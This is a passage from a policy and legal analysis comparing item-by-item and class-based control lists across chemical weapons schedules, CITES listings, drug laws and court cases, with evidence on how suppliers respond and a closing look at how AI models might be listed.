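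A Canadian emergency team also tried the prototype on a laptop during a 2022 chemical-incident exercise with Australia, Britain and the United States. The Stimson Center concluded from its testing that the tool worked quickly "under the right circumstances" but was not ready for frontline officers. It could not read a declaration form or check a batch of chemicals, its interface was hard to use, and each computer needed its own copy of the software and database. The published results show that the method can work, but they do not include an error rate, so an officer cannot judge from them how reliable it is.

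Costanzi has since written a new program, Chemical Match Finder for Chemical Weapons Control Lists (CMF-CW), which American University offers free on the web with no installation needed. It uses his own matching engine instead of the commercial one and covers the convention's schedules, the Australia Group's precursors and a list of military chemicals from the Wassenaar Arrangement, another export-control group. The university's announcement includes no test results, so it is unclear how far the new engine has solved the conversion problem.

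The OPCW's online database lists known members of each family individually, much like the indicative lists under the Stockholm Convention, so it can't include a chemical that nobody has reported. A program that stores the generic structure can identify a new member if the exporter gives a systematic chemical name or a structural identifier from which the program can derive the chemical's structure.

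Officers rarely have structural identifiers. Costanzi and colleagues suggest adding them to safety data sheets, which suppliers in many countries must already provide with hazardous chemicals. This would cost little and would help honest exporters most. Officers would still need to choose some shipments for laboratory analysis, because no program that reads paperwork can detect a false label.

### When a class is easier to enforce than a name

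The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora (CITES) has 185 parties and covers more than 40,900 species. Appendix I bans most commercial trade in the species it lists, and Appendix II allows trade with permits. Officers enforcing the treaty usually see planks, skins or dried fins rather than whole animals or living trees, and products from a threatened species can look just like those from a common one.

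Article II, paragraph 2(b) of CITES lets the parties list a species on Appendix II even if trade does not threaten it, provided that officers are unlikely to be able to tell it from a listed species by its appearance. The parties can also list a whole genus (a group of closely related species) or family (a group of related genera).

Listing a whole genus can make identification easier, as it did for rosewoods. Before 2016, the parties to CITES had listed only some of the roughly 300 species of *Dalbergia*. A trader could label valuable timber as an unlisted species, and an officer looking at sawn planks had little chance of proving otherwise. In 2016 the parties listed the rest of the genus on Appendix II, so an officer now has to recognise only that the wood is *Dalbergia*, which is much easier than identifying the species.

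Some of the burden fell on people who trade in common species. *Dalbergia sissoo* grows widely in South Asia, where craftsmen use it for furniture and handicrafts, and a CITES committee paper gives it as an example of a look-alike that may not be of conservation concern. In 2019, India and three of its neighbours proposed removing it from the appendix, but the other parties refused. The parties did exempt finished musical instruments made from most listed rosewoods that year, after musicians and instrument makers complained about the permits. Instruments are easy to recognise, so the exemption did not bring back the problem of identifying the wood.

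The parties applied the same reasoning to requiem sharks, a family that supplies much of the trade in shark fins. In 2022 Panama proposed listing 54 species, 19 because of their conservation status and 35 because they looked similar. Japan wanted to list only the 19, and Peru wanted to leave out the blue shark, but the parties rejected both ideas and listed the whole family. Japan's list would have matched the sharks' conservation status more closely, but officers would have had to identify the species of each dried fin, and a smuggler could have evaded the controls just by writing the name of an unlisted shark on the form.

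Even when a CITES appendix lists only a genus or family, permits and trade reports must still identify the species, according to CITES's *Higher Taxon Listings in the Appendices* (2024). But a class listing lets an officer stop a shipment that has no permit before anyone has determined which species it contains. Much of the work of identifying the species then falls to the exporter and the authority that issues the permit. This is sensible because exporting countries often have better evidence. In the shark fin trade, for example, the fishing crew sees the whole shark, while a customs officer in another country sees only the fin.

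Critics think the parties use the look-alike rule too freely. DGHT (2025), a German society for the study and keeping of reptiles and amphibians, opposes listing look-alikes where identification keys already exist. The objection is sound if officers can use the key on the goods they inspect, but a key for live snakes may be little help with a leather belt. The objection will become stronger as DNA tests get faster and cheaper, because look-alike listings depend on officers being unable to tell species apart.

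The parties disagree about how to read the rule. In 2025 the United Kingdom proposed an official study of it. The amended proposal received 79 votes to 40 in committee, one vote short of the required two-thirds, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 November* (2025). At the same meeting, the parties refused to list two genera of rattlesnakes but agreed to list a genus of small sharks called smoothhounds.

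### Which features make membership easy to establish

A class is easy to enforce when the person checking an item can detect the difference that defines the class. Customs officers find a family of chemicals harder to check than a named chemical, because the name is on the papers but recognising the family requires working out the structure. With shark fins, officers can see the family resemblance but nobody at the port can confirm the species, so a family is easier to check. Drafters should therefore decide who will apply an entry, and with what equipment, before they choose how broad to make it.

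Membership is hardest to establish when it depends on something that can't be determined by examining the item, such as its country of origin. In 2025 several African states proposed removing the giraffes of eight countries, but not the rest, from CITES Appendix II. The campaign group IFAW objected that traders deal in bones, carvings and pieces of skin that are hard to tell apart, and that CITES guidance advises against splitting a species. Opponents at the meeting also cited enforcement problems, and the parties rejected the proposal. Chemical definitions that depend on what a substance breaks down into or how it affects the mind have a similar weakness.

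Class membership is also easier to decide when the defining feature is stable. A molecule keeps its parent structure when a chemist adds an isotope, but the members of a genus can change when biologists revise their classification. CITES's *Higher Taxon Listings in the Appendices* (2025) explains that listing a genus automatically covers its undiscovered species, whereas listing all its known species does not. Pangolins, which the parties have listed species by species, prompted this discussion. Reclassified species are more awkward to handle than newly discovered ones. When biologists moved an unlisted tree frog into a listed genus, the parties handled the change through a formal proposal instead of treating the frog as covered automatically. In 2025 they agreed that the CITES Secretariat should check, with the scientific committees, whether any proposed change of name or grouping would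 alter what the treaty protects.

Mixtures need an additional rule because a chemical structure identifies a molecule but doesn't show how much of it is present. The amount hardly matters for a blend of two mustard agents, since both are on Schedule 1. For an industrial product that contains a few listed molecules among thousands of others, the entry has to set a concentration limit, such as the 3 per cent limit for medium-chain chlorinated paraffins, and laboratories need a reliable way to measure the concentration.

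## How precise a prohibition must be in law

A customs officer who cannot classify a shipment can hold it until a laboratory identifies it, but the sender needs to know whether it is legal before shipping it, especially if a wrong guess can mean prison. Most legal systems therefore forbid the state to punish anyone under a law whose reach that person could not have foreseen. This rule, called the principle of legality, limits how loosely a legislature can write a class entry that defines a crime.

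### The principle in Europe, the United States and Germany

Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids courts to convict anyone for an act that was not a crime when it was committed. The European Court of Human Rights has held that it also means the law must define an offence clearly and judges must not extend a criminal law by analogy to the disadvantage of the accused. Earlier judgments count as part of the law, so a loosely worded statute can become clear enough as courts interpret it.

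American courts derive their void-for-vagueness doctrine from the constitutional guarantee of due process. They strike down a criminal law if it does not give people of ordinary intelligence fair warning of what it prohibits, or if it lets police, prosecutors and juries apply it arbitrarily.

Article 103(2) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, allows an act to be punished only if the law made it a crime before it was committed. German courts also require clear definitions, and they don't let judges interpret a statute beyond the ordinary meaning of its words.

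The ban on analogy does not by itself rule out a similarity test, because the ban stops judges from extending a law beyond its wording, and a similarity test is part of the wording. People must still be able to predict the result of the comparison, and American defendants have argued that people cannot.

### Vitamin C in a French supermarket

The European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Cantoni v. France* (1996) shows how much uncertainty Article 7 permits. Michel Cantoni managed a supermarket in Sens that sold vitamin C, hydrogen peroxide, surgical alcohol and mineral supplements. French law allowed only pharmacists to sell medicines, which it defined as anything presented as treating or preventing disease, or anything people might take to restore, correct or modify their bodily functions. A court fined Cantoni 10,000 francs.

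Cantoni argued that he could not have known which products the definition covered. French appeal courts disagreed about them. The court in Douai treated vitamin C as a medicine in April 1987 but not in February 1988. The European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined cases before the Court did, sided with Cantoni by 15 votes to 9.

The Court unanimously ruled against Cantoni. It accepted that legislatures often use general categories instead of exhaustive lists, and that such categories have grey areas. A definition satisfies Article 7 if it is clear "in the large majority of cases". France had argued that a list was impractical because there were thousands of products and the number changed almost daily. Cantoni replied that a list was possible, but the judges declined to say which method was better.

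The judges based their decision on the record of the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such matters, which since at least 1957 had never upheld a ruling that a product of this kind was not a medicine. They added that people in business can be expected to take legal advice, and that a lawyer would have warned Cantoni that he "ran a real risk of prosecution".

A person may know that they risk prosecution without knowing what the law forbids. Most of the lower courts that had considered hydrogen peroxide thought it was not a medicine, so even a good lawyer could only have predicted for Cantoni how a court would rule. The judgment therefore gives legislatures considerable freedom when they regulate professionals. It helps less with a new class entry, which courts have not had forty years to interpret.

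### When the government's own chemists disagree

The American similarity test failed in *United States v. Forbes* (1992), a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado. Prosecutors charged Damon Forbes and others with distributing AET, which they called an analogue of the hallucinogens DMT and DET. The drug company Upjohn had marketed AET as an antidepressant in 1960 and withdrawn it a few years later because of toxic side effects. Two chemical manufacturers still sold AET to the public without restriction, and the defendants allegedly bought it by mail from one of them.

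A DEA chemist testified that AET was substantially similar to the two listed drugs, DMT and DET, because all three belong to the tryptamine family. A second DEA chemist testified that it was not, because the nitrogen atom in the amine group is bonded to one carbon atom in AET and to three in DMT and DET. Two university pharmacologists also thought the structures were not substantially similar. The first chemist conceded that reputable scientists disagreed even about how to decide the question.

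The same prosecutors' office had declined to charge Forbes over AET in 1990, relying on the second chemist's report, and Forbes had obtained a copy of it. Judge Babcock found that "nothing changed in the intervening two years except the personalities" of the prosecutors and their chosen chemist. He dismissed the case because the law, as applied to AET, failed to give fair warning and allowed arbitrary enforcement.

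He contrasted AET with "cocaine base", a technical term that another court had upheld because scientists agreed on its meaning. The distinction is useful because an ordinary person who understands neither "cocaine base" nor "substantially similar chemical structure" can still get a settled answer about the first by asking a chemist.

The ruling covered only AET and these unusual facts. In *United States v. Klecker* (2002), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia restated the general rule that judges assess vagueness on the facts of the case before them. Defendants whose conduct a law clearly covers cannot argue that the law might be unclear for someone else. Defendants therefore have to challenge the similarity test one drug at a time, and even a successful challenge leaves the test in force for every other drug. The approach also gives an agency a reason not to put its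 chemists' doubts in writing.

### What a knowledge requirement can cure

Judge Babcock also objected that the Analogue Act did not require defendants to know that a drug resembled a listed one. The Supreme Court addressed this objection in *McFadden v. United States* (2015). Stephen McFadden had supplied a Virginia video store with "bath salts", powders containing three stimulants, for $15 a gram. He compared them to cocaine and crystal meth, but labelled some as containing no controlled drugs "or analogues".

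The Court held that prosecutors must prove the defendant knew he was dealing with a controlled substance. They can show that he knew the substance was controlled, even if he didn't know what it was. Alternatively, they can show that he knew which analogue he had and the features that make it one, even if he had never heard of the Act. The trial judge had not fully explained this to the jury, so the Court sent the case back for the appeals court to decide whether the mistake mattered.

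McFadden had argued that the Act would be too vague unless prosecutors had to prove that he knew those features. The Court replied that a knowledge requirement reduces vagueness, but that his proposal would not solve the problem if the similarity test itself had no definite meaning. It did not decide whether the test has one.

A knowledge requirement protects a courier who thinks a packet contains soap, but it does not settle which compounds fall within the class. If chemists disagree about a compound, as they did about AET, nobody can know in advance that its structure is substantially similar to that of a listed drug. Prosecutors could still try to prove that the seller believed the compound was controlled, using evidence such as concealment, and let the jury decide whether the structures are similar enough.

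Chief Justice Roberts agreed with the result but doubted that knowing a drug's identity should be enough. He illustrated this by asking which of two cough suppressants, dextromethorphan and hydrocodone, is controlled (hydrocodone is). His doubt matters more for a large structural class. On the majority's reasoning, a chemist who knows which molecule is in a flask, but has not noticed that a class entry covers it, would seem to have no defence.

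### Germany's attempt to use its medicines law

German prosecutors tried to use a general law written for another purpose against drugs that were not named on the country's narcotics list. Authorities found the first synthetic cannabinoids in the herbal mixture "Spice" in 2008 and added them to the list in 2009. Manufacturers then switched to slightly altered versions that were not listed, and prosecutors charged the sellers with marketing unsafe medicines.

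Two of these sellers' cases went to the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose judgment appears in Spanish as *Sentencia de 10 de julio de 2014* (2014). Mr D. sold packets in a hemp shop, generally labelled as air freshener and as unfit for consumption, and received a suspended sentence of 21 months. Mr G. received four and a half years in prison and a fine of €200,000 for 87 offences.

Both convictions depended on the word "modify" in the EU definition of medicines. Much like the French law in *Cantoni*, that definition included substances that people take to restore, correct or modify bodily functions. A drug that makes people high modifies how the body works, but EU Law Radar's *Case C-358/13, D* explains that German courts and scholars were split over whether that was enough to make it a medicine. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had treated some recreational drugs as medicines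 under an older national definition.

The EU court accepted that "modify" normally covers both good and bad effects. But it read the word alongside "restore" and "correct", and in light of the directive's aim of protecting health. It concluded that a medicine must be able to benefit health, so harmful substances that people take only to get high were not medicines. The German court then released two other convicted sellers, according to UNODC (2014). British judges later relied on the EU ruling in the nitrous oxide cases.

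Strictly speaking, "modify" was ambiguous rather than vague, because it had two fairly definite meanings and courts had to choose one. *Vagueness as Impossibility*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, points out that ambiguous laws can also fail to warn people, and calls it arbitrary that American courts strike down only vague ones. The German sellers are an example, because knowledge of chemistry could not have told them which meaning a court would adopt.

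A case note, *Synthetic Marijuana Not a "Medicinal Product"* (2017), concludes that medicines law is unsuitable for punishing the sale of new drugs. In a statement to the German parliament, Thomasius (2016) explained that the EU ruling had left a gap in criminal liability for drugs not yet on the narcotics list. Parliament passed a new law on 22 September 2016, as the health ministry announced in *Besser vor Gesundheitsgefahren durch so genannte 'Legal Highs' schützen* (2016). The law took effect in November, 28 months after the ruling.

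Germany's Neue-psychoaktive-Stoffe-Gesetz bans whole groups of substances, at first mainly synthetic cannabinoids and phenethylamines, according to a government press release reprinted by DocCheck (2016). The law replaced a disputed word with structural definitions that a chemist can check. In June 2025 the health ministry's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Neue-psychoaktive-Stoffe-Gesetzes* (2025) proposed a second annex of individually named substances, which would make the law a hybrid of group and individual listing.

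### Vague and broad are different complaints

A class is vague if people cannot tell what belongs to it, and broad if it covers many things. A class can be one without being the other, as these examples show. The purity example is invented.

| | Covers little | Covers a great deal |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Phosgene | The sarin family in the chemical weapons schedules |
| Vague | Phosgene of unreasonably high purity | Any substance substantially similar to a listed drug |

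The principle of legality requires a prohibition to be clear, but it can still be broad. The sarin family has more than two million members, yet a chemist can tell whether a given molecule belongs to it. The Congressional Research Service reports complaints about the breadth and fit of the American fentanyl class, which a vagueness challenge would not address.

Making a prohibition less vague can make it too broad. Suppose Congress replaced "substantially similar" with a rule that two molecules are similar if they share 60 per cent of their atoms, excluding hydrogen. The rule would be exact once chemists had agreed how to count shared atoms, but it would also cover naloxone, the overdose antidote, which shares 22 of its 24 non-hydrogen atoms (about 92 per cent) with the painkiller oxycodone.

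Courts offer much less protection against prohibitions that are too broad. Complaints like those about Britain's 2016 definition of synthetic cannabinoids usually have to go to the legislature, so exemptions and a quick way to remove harmless substances matter a great deal when a structural definition is broad.

### Why treaty wording reaches the criminal courts

Treaties bind states, so no one can be imprisoned under a treaty annex alone. But the Chemical Weapons Convention and the United Nations drug treaties require their parties to create criminal offences, and national drafters often copy the annex or refer to it. In *Cantoni*, France argued that its definition came almost word for word from a European directive. The European Court of Human Rights held that this did not exempt the definition from Article 7, and there is no obvious reason to treat wording from a treaty annex differently.

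Unclear wording in an annex can give a defendant a defence at trial. A person charged over deuterated sarin could dispute the meaning of "methyl". An importer charged over a chemical that "potentially degrades" to a listed pollutant could ask how much of it has to degrade. National drafters can make the wording more precise, but if each country does so differently, the same shipment may be a crime in one country and lawful in another. That obstructs extradition, which usually requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries.

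Some national laws refer to whichever version of an annex is in force, so new entries apply automatically. This can raise a separate problem about who defines the crime. In 2016 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a criminal provision on beef labelling, partly under Article 103(2), because it let a ministry decide which breaches of European rules were punishable. A class entry has an advantage here because it can cover a new substance without any change to the text that parliament approved.

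### Whether states can consent to items that do not exist

Some governments object to class entries because accepting one gives a state duties about future items that its officials have never considered. When items are listed by name, governments have a chance to examine each addition, object to it and, under some treaties, opt out.

One answer is that states consent to a description, and general words in treaties routinely apply to things that appear later. The International Court of Justice took this view in 2009, in a dispute over an 1858 treaty that let Costa Rica use a river on its border with Nicaragua for "commerce". The judges held that the word covered carrying tourists, although nobody had that trade in mind in 1858. They reasoned that parties that choose a general term for a treaty of unlimited duration must be presumed to expect its meaning to develop.

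This answer works well for an exact structural definition, since a government can work out its limits before signing. It works poorly for a similarity test, because the state would be consenting to whatever others later judge to be similar. Even with an exact definition, a government cannot foresee whether a member of the class will later become a valuable medicine or industrial material. The parties can address this by reviewing the class regularly and letting a state apply to exempt a member when a lawful use appears.

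### Ways to reduce the uncertainty

In an advance ruling, an authority decides on request, before anyone acts, whether an item belongs to a class. European customs authorities already issue binding rulings on how they will classify goods, and American exporters can ask the Commerce Department to classify a product. Forbes had only an informal substitute, a report that prosecutors had once decided not to charge him. A formal ruling on AET would have given him a reliable answer and forced DEA to settle its internal disagreement.

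Rulings mainly help people who are willing to identify themselves. A dishonest manufacturer could submit one variant after another until the authority cleared one, so it makes sense to rule only on products that the applicant actually plans to sell. The authority should be free to reverse a ruling, but only for future conduct.

Non-exhaustive examples have fewer drawbacks. The French definition of medicines included some, such as certain dietary products with added chemicals. Examples are most useful near the boundary of the class, and should include items on both sides. They protect people better if the law also bars prosecution of anyone who relied on a published statement that an item was outside the class. The optional list under the American fentanyl law gives no such protection.

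Legislatures can also attach civil consequences, such as seizure or a modest fine, to borderline items in a class and keep criminal penalties for items that clearly belong to it. The US Supreme Court said in 1982 that it tolerates more imprecision in civil laws because the consequences are less severe. The European Court of Human Rights looks at a penalty's nature and severity, so a heavy punitive fine may fall under Article 7 even if the law calls it civil.

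Germany's 2016 law bans possession of the listed groups but reserves criminal penalties for acts such as dealing and manufacture. Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act also contains civil measures, as Burgess notes, and makes it a crime to breach a prohibition order. If an order names the product, its recipient knows what is banned as precisely as if the statute had listed it, however loosely the statute defines the class. But sales made before the order may go unpunished, which is tolerable for a mild stimulant but not for a nerve agent.

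## How suppliers respond to item lists and to class controls

Suppliers who want to avoid a prohibition study its wording closely. Most of the evidence on how they respond comes from drug markets, where China and the United States have controlled whole families of drugs since 2018.

### The cycle under a list of names

When officials list a substance, suppliers switch to a related one that is not listed. Laboratories eventually detect the new substance, officials list it, and suppliers switch again. Chemical companies openly made similar substitutions when regulators restricted PFAS a few at a time.

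European drug makers have repeatedly switched to new substitutes for BMK, a long-controlled precursor of amphetamine, as the EU listed earlier ones. Officials call these substitutes designer precursors, meaning close relatives of a listed chemical with no known lawful use outside research. The EU listed one, APAAN, at the end of 2013, and seizures of it dropped sharply. APAA replaced it in 2018, and drug makers were already turning to MAPA before the EU listed both in 2020. The EU had to list further substitutes in 2022 and 2023, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2025).

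Seizures of designer precursors for all drugs fell from 53 tonnes in 2013 to 7 in 2015, then climbed to 70 in 2018. They had fallen to 17 tonnes by 2021 and reached 131 in 2023, when they made up about 90 per cent of the key precursors seized. Seizures depend on police effort and on a few large shipments, so the falls are weak evidence that listing worked. The later increases are better evidence that suppliers could still get what they needed. The European Commission concedes that listing a substance can easily take a year and that criminals need less time to design a new one.

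The cycle also appears in finished drugs. After the Netherlands controlled the stimulants 3-MMC and 3-CMC, a related drug, 2-MMC, began to replace them. The European Union Drugs Agency's *New psychoactive substances* (2025) reports that about half the samples sold as 3-MMC and tested by 12 drug-checking services in the first half of 2024 contained 2-MMC instead.

The international lists lag behind the chemicals found in the precursor incidents that governments report to the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB). INCB's *Precursors* (2025) records that fewer than 15 per cent of the 147 chemicals reported between November 2023 and November 2024 were under international control. This figure counts each chemical once, regardless of the quantity found, so it does not show what share of the trade by weight was in unlisted chemicals. Some of the unlisted chemicals may also have large lawful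 markets, which would make them poor candidates for strict control.

### A model of the cycle

Suppose officials need 12 months to list a variant after it goes on sale, and suppliers need 3 months to bring out a new one. Suppliers who start on a replacement as soon as a variant goes on sale will have it ready 9 months before that variant is listed. Under an item-by-item list, an unlisted product is therefore always on sale. Halving the listing time would not change this, because 6 months is still longer than 3.

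Now suppose a class entry covers 90 per cent of workable variants, and suppliers try variants at random. Only one attempt in ten falls outside the class, so an escape comes on average every

10 × 3 = 30 months.

Officials take 12 months to list each escaped variant by name, so an unlisted product is on sale for about

12/30 = 40%

of the time. (The exact figure is nearer 34 per cent, because some escapes come close together and their months on sale overlap.) Here faster listing does help. If officials needed only 6 months, the rough figure would fall to 20 per cent.

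The result depends heavily on coverage. If the class covered 75 per cent of workable variants instead of 90, a new variant outside the class would appear every 12 months on average, as fast as officials could list them, and the class entry would lose much of its advantage.

The model overstates the benefit of class entries because suppliers do not search at random. The definition is public, so a chemist can check a proposed molecule against it before starting three months of work. If this raises the share of attempts that fall outside the class from one in ten to one in four, the effect is the same as cutting coverage from 90 to 75 per cent. A supplier who tries only variants outside the class needs only three months to find a replacement, as before, and an unlisted product is always on sale again. The model also omits unrelated drugs with similar effects, which may be the easiest replacements.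 British officials had to revise their draft nitazene definition several times as new compounds turned up outside it.

The model understates how well class entries work in one respect, because it assumes that a variant outside the class sells as well as the product it replaces. If the class covers all the variants that are cheap to make and that buyers like, the remaining ones may never sell well.

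### Sixteen precursors listed together

The Commission on Narcotic Drugs tried a small version of class control in March 2024 by listing sixteen near-identical precursors, many of which nobody had yet seized. EU seizures of precursors and related unlisted chemicals then fell from 178 tonnes in 2023 to 64 tonnes in 2024. EUDA's *Drug supply, production and precursors* (2026) attributes the fall to the listing.

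The figures cannot prove that. The 2023 total was a record, over three times the ten-year average of about 54 tonnes, so some fall was likely anyway. The number of amphetamine laboratories dismantled by police also rose from 93 in 2023 to 110 in 2024, and the number of MDMA laboratories rose from 36 to 59. These counts do not measure output, but they give no sign that production collapsed.

At the Commission's 2026 session, the EU's representative said that criminals had needed two years to find alternatives, according to CND Blog's *Plenary*. The delay was probably a little shorter, because EUDA reports that Spain seized 2 tonnes of new, uncontrolled BMK substitutes in 2025, within 21 months of the vote. It was still longer than the model allows for a single named chemical.

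A list of names can still stop large shipments of a chemical that suppliers have not yet replaced. In March 2025, governments used INCB's system for announcing exports to stop 3 tons of a fentanyl precursor that had come under international control three months earlier. That amount could have made between 1.4 and 3.3 tons of fentanyl, according to UN Ukraine.

INCB's voluntary watch list for industry, which needs no treaty vote, already has extended definitions that cover common derivatives of the listed chemicals, according to an INCB presentation. The European Commission has proposed binding rules that would make it easier to ban whole families of designer precursors. Commission officials considered class entries covering about 100 to 400 substances.

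### Synthetic cannabinoids before and after China's class control

China is a major source of new drugs, and it has controlled synthetic cannabinoids both by name and as a class. *Legislating novel psychoactive substances* (Rock, Treble and Copeland, 2026) compared the dates of British, Chinese and UN controls with the drugs that laboratories found in people who died in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. China listed 5F-ADB, a leading synthetic cannabinoid, by name in 2018. A Chinese class definition covering many families of synthetic cannabinoids took effect in July 2021.

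| Detections in deaths | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5F-ADB (listed by name in 2018) | 50 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 5F-MDMB-PICA | 1 | 22 | 14 | 3 | 0 |
| MDMB-4en-PINACA | 0 | 11 | 41 | 23 | 7 |
| ADB-BUTINACA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33 | 1 |
| All synthetic cannabinoids | 87 | 63 | 89 | 112 | 14 |

After the 2018 listing, 5F-ADB almost disappeared, but other cannabinoids replaced it and the cannabinoid total soon passed its old level. After the class control, the total fell by 88 per cent in a year and nothing replaced the lost products in 2022. This is the best evidence that the form of the entry mattered, because the country, the drug family and the method of counting stayed the same.

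This evidence is still only a comparison of dates. Rock and colleagues ran no statistical tests, and they accept that policing, prices and users' preferences may have contributed. Laboratories also find only the drugs they test for, so they may have missed some replacements. European seizures of synthetic cannabinoid powder fell too, from 503 kilograms in 2022 to 10 kilograms in 2023, according to EUDA. But 2022 was the year after China's control began, so supply did not stop at once, perhaps because old stocks remained.

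Where a drug was controlled seems to have mattered at least as much as how the control was worded. Britain had broad definitions of synthetic cannabinoids for years, and from 2016 its Psychoactive Substances Act covered nearly everything else, yet detections of synthetic cannabinoids in deaths reached their highest level in 2021. A ban in the country that manufactures a drug can stop exports to every market, while a ban in a country where people use it relies on customs officers finding small packets in the post.

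Some suppliers found ways around the Chinese definition. Three of the 14 detections in 2022 were of compounds it did not cover. Producers also introduced a new type of synthetic cannabinoid, called OXIZIDs, which never became widespread. In 2023, police found illicit laboratories in Europe making synthetic cannabinoids.

Another new group, the semi-synthetic cannabinoids, has been more successful. Producers make most of these by modifying compounds from the cannabis plant. Laboratories first reported them in Europe in 2022 and had identified 24 by the end of 2024. Legal hemp explains their spread better than China's control does, although the timing suggests a response to the control. The United States legalised hemp in 2018, which gave producers a cheap raw material, and the first products came to Europe from there. Sellers marketed them as legal alternatives to cannabis, and shops and vending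 machines stocked them. China's control may have left more room for them, but they would probably have spread without it.

### Fentanyl-related substances

The American class order of February 2018 and China's class control of May 2019 came 15 months apart, so their effects are hard to separate, but new fentanyl analogues did become rarer. The EUDA counted 38 fentanyl derivatives in a wave from 2012 to 2019, but all seven new opioids reported in Europe in 2024 were nitazenes.

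The European Commission cites Justice Department testimony that class control significantly slowed the introduction of new analogues in the United States. The department was not neutral, because it includes the DEA, which issued the class order. Most of the 89 per cent fall that supporters quote also disappears when the analogues listed by name are counted.

Detections of new fentanyl analogues in British deaths fell before China controlled these drugs as a class in 2019, so the class control can't have caused that fall. Detections of all new opioids peaked at 82 in 2017, and 51 of these were of carfentanil, a fentanyl analogue. China listed carfentanil by name that year, and there were no detections of it in 2018. The total for all new fentanyl analogues had dropped to 17 by then. The named listing may have helped, but so may the end of a local outbreak.

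American seizure data have a similar problem. Customs officers seized more than 116 kilograms of fentanyl sent directly from China in 2017 and less than 200 grams in 2019, according to *Shifting North American drug markets and challenges for the system of care*. That period begins well before the class control. China had also controlled fentanyl itself and eleven analogues by name since 1996, as *The Evolving Regulatory Landscape for Fentanyl* notes, so the class entry did not change the legal status of the main drug in those parcels. Fentanyl remained plentiful in the United States, and stricter enforcement or a shift to making it in Mexico with Chinese precursors would explain the fall in seizures better than the class control.

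EUDA's data for 2023 show carfentanil, a fentanyl derivative, in 24 per cent of seizures of new opioids, and more of it was seized by weight than of any other new opioid. EUDA therefore goes too far in saying that legal controls led to the "rapid disappearance" of fentanyl derivatives from Europe. Class control seems to have discouraged suppliers from inventing analogues more than from selling one that already had customers.

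### The spread of nitazenes and orphines

Isotonitazene, the first nitazene to become widely known on the drug market, appeared in Europe and North America in 2019, according to *Nitazenes*. Many researchers connect its appearance with the controls on fentanyls. *Detection of Nitazenes (2-Benzylbenzimidazoles)*, for example, describes the American and Chinese class bans as "associated with" the emergence of unrelated opioids. The connection is plausible, because suppliers who can no longer sell new fentanyl analogues have a strong reason to look for other drugs. But they had begun looking before either ban. Laboratories found AH-7921, another opioid unrelated to fentanyl, in British deaths in 2013.

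Nitazenes also took several years to spread. European authorities seized 380 nitazene tablets in 2022 and more than 50,000 in 2024, according to EUDA's *European Drug Report 2026* (2026). The rapid growth therefore began at least three years after China's control of fentanyls. The timing better fits the Taliban's 2022 ban on opium growing, since dealers short of heroin might add nitazenes. However, large opium stocks have so far kept heroin available in Europe, which weakens that explanation. China's control and the Taliban's ban may both have contributed, but the available figures do not show how much.

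UNODC's *China* (2025) reports that China listed ten nitazenes by name before it controlled the whole family with a generic definition on 1 July 2025. The UN had counted 30 nitazenes by then and 34 by December, according to CND Blog's *Reconvened 68th Session CND* (2025). Suppliers had therefore not run out of new nitazenes, although some of the four additions may have been on sale before anyone reported them. Britain adopted its own class control the same year, so it will be hard to attribute any fall in British deaths to one country's control.

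Orphines are the obvious replacement. Drink and Drugs News' *NPS still being detected in Europe* reports nine new ones and says that China's ban may be redirecting the market. However, European detections of orphines began to increase in mid-2024, a year before the class control, so the ban did not start the change, though it may have sped it up. Suppliers may have been responding to the named listings or preparing for a wider ban they expected.

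Suppliers have moved from one family of opioids to the next, and the overall number of new opioids has not fallen much. EUDA's *New health risks for Europeans in a fast-moving drug market* (2026) reports seven new opioids in Europe in 2024 and another seven in 2025. During the earlier wave, about five new fentanyl derivatives appeared each year.

### Whether the replacements were more harmful

Rock and colleagues warn of a "potency paradox", in which banning one drug pushes people towards stronger ones, but their stimulant example is unconvincing. They suggest that Britain's 2016 ban on psychoactive substances sent users back to cocaine. Detections of cocaine in deaths did rise from 502 in 2015 to 1,779 in 2022, but they had already more than doubled between 2011 and 2015. New stimulants accounted for only 114 detections in their peak year, so users who gave them up can explain at most a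 small part of the increase. In Germany, too, new substances became rarer after the 2016 law on groups of drugs, and many users went back to established ones. Whether that harmed them depends on what they had been taking.

The shift from synthetic to semi-synthetic cannabinoids may have reduced harm. Synthetic cannabinoids are often very potent and can kill, while semi-synthetic ones seem to act more like cannabis. But there is little research on the semi-synthetic ones, and gummies containing two of them poisoned about 30 people in Hungary in June 2024. The two groups also have partly different buyers. Synthetic cannabinoids are a particular problem in prisons, whereas shops have sold semi-synthetic ones openly.

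Opioids are the most worrying case. EUDA links the fentanyl derivatives of 2012 to 2019 to an estimated 285 deaths in at least eight European outbreaks. In 2023, nitazenes were involved in 163 deaths in Estonia and Latvia. England and Wales had 195 nitazene deaths in 2024, nearly four times as many as the year before, according to Reuters. All these totals may be too low because laboratories do not always test for new opioids, and the fentanyl total covers only known outbreaks. Still, nitazenes have probably killed more people in Europe than the fentanyl derivatives they replaced.

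Europe would not necessarily have been safer without class control of fentanyls. Suppliers could have kept selling new fentanyl analogues, some as dangerous as carfentanil, and might have added nitazenes anyway when heroin seemed likely to run short. The deaths are a stronger argument for preparing for the next family of opioids before a class control takes effect, by giving laboratories reference samples of likely replacements and ensuring emergency services have enough naloxone.

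## Listing AI models by name, by technical threshold or by capability

Anyone drafting a control list for AI must first decide what counts as one item. Chemists can disagree about whether isotopically labelled sarin is still sarin, but they agree that the item being listed is a molecule. An "AI model" can mean a file, a product, a family of related files or a working system, and each definition would produce a different list.

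### What the listed item would be

The narrowest item a regulator could list is a specific set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model responds. The regulator could identify a file of weights by its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. But changing one number among billions produces a new hash and leaves the model's behaviour practically the same, so a list of hashes would be even easier to evade than a list of chemical registry numbers.

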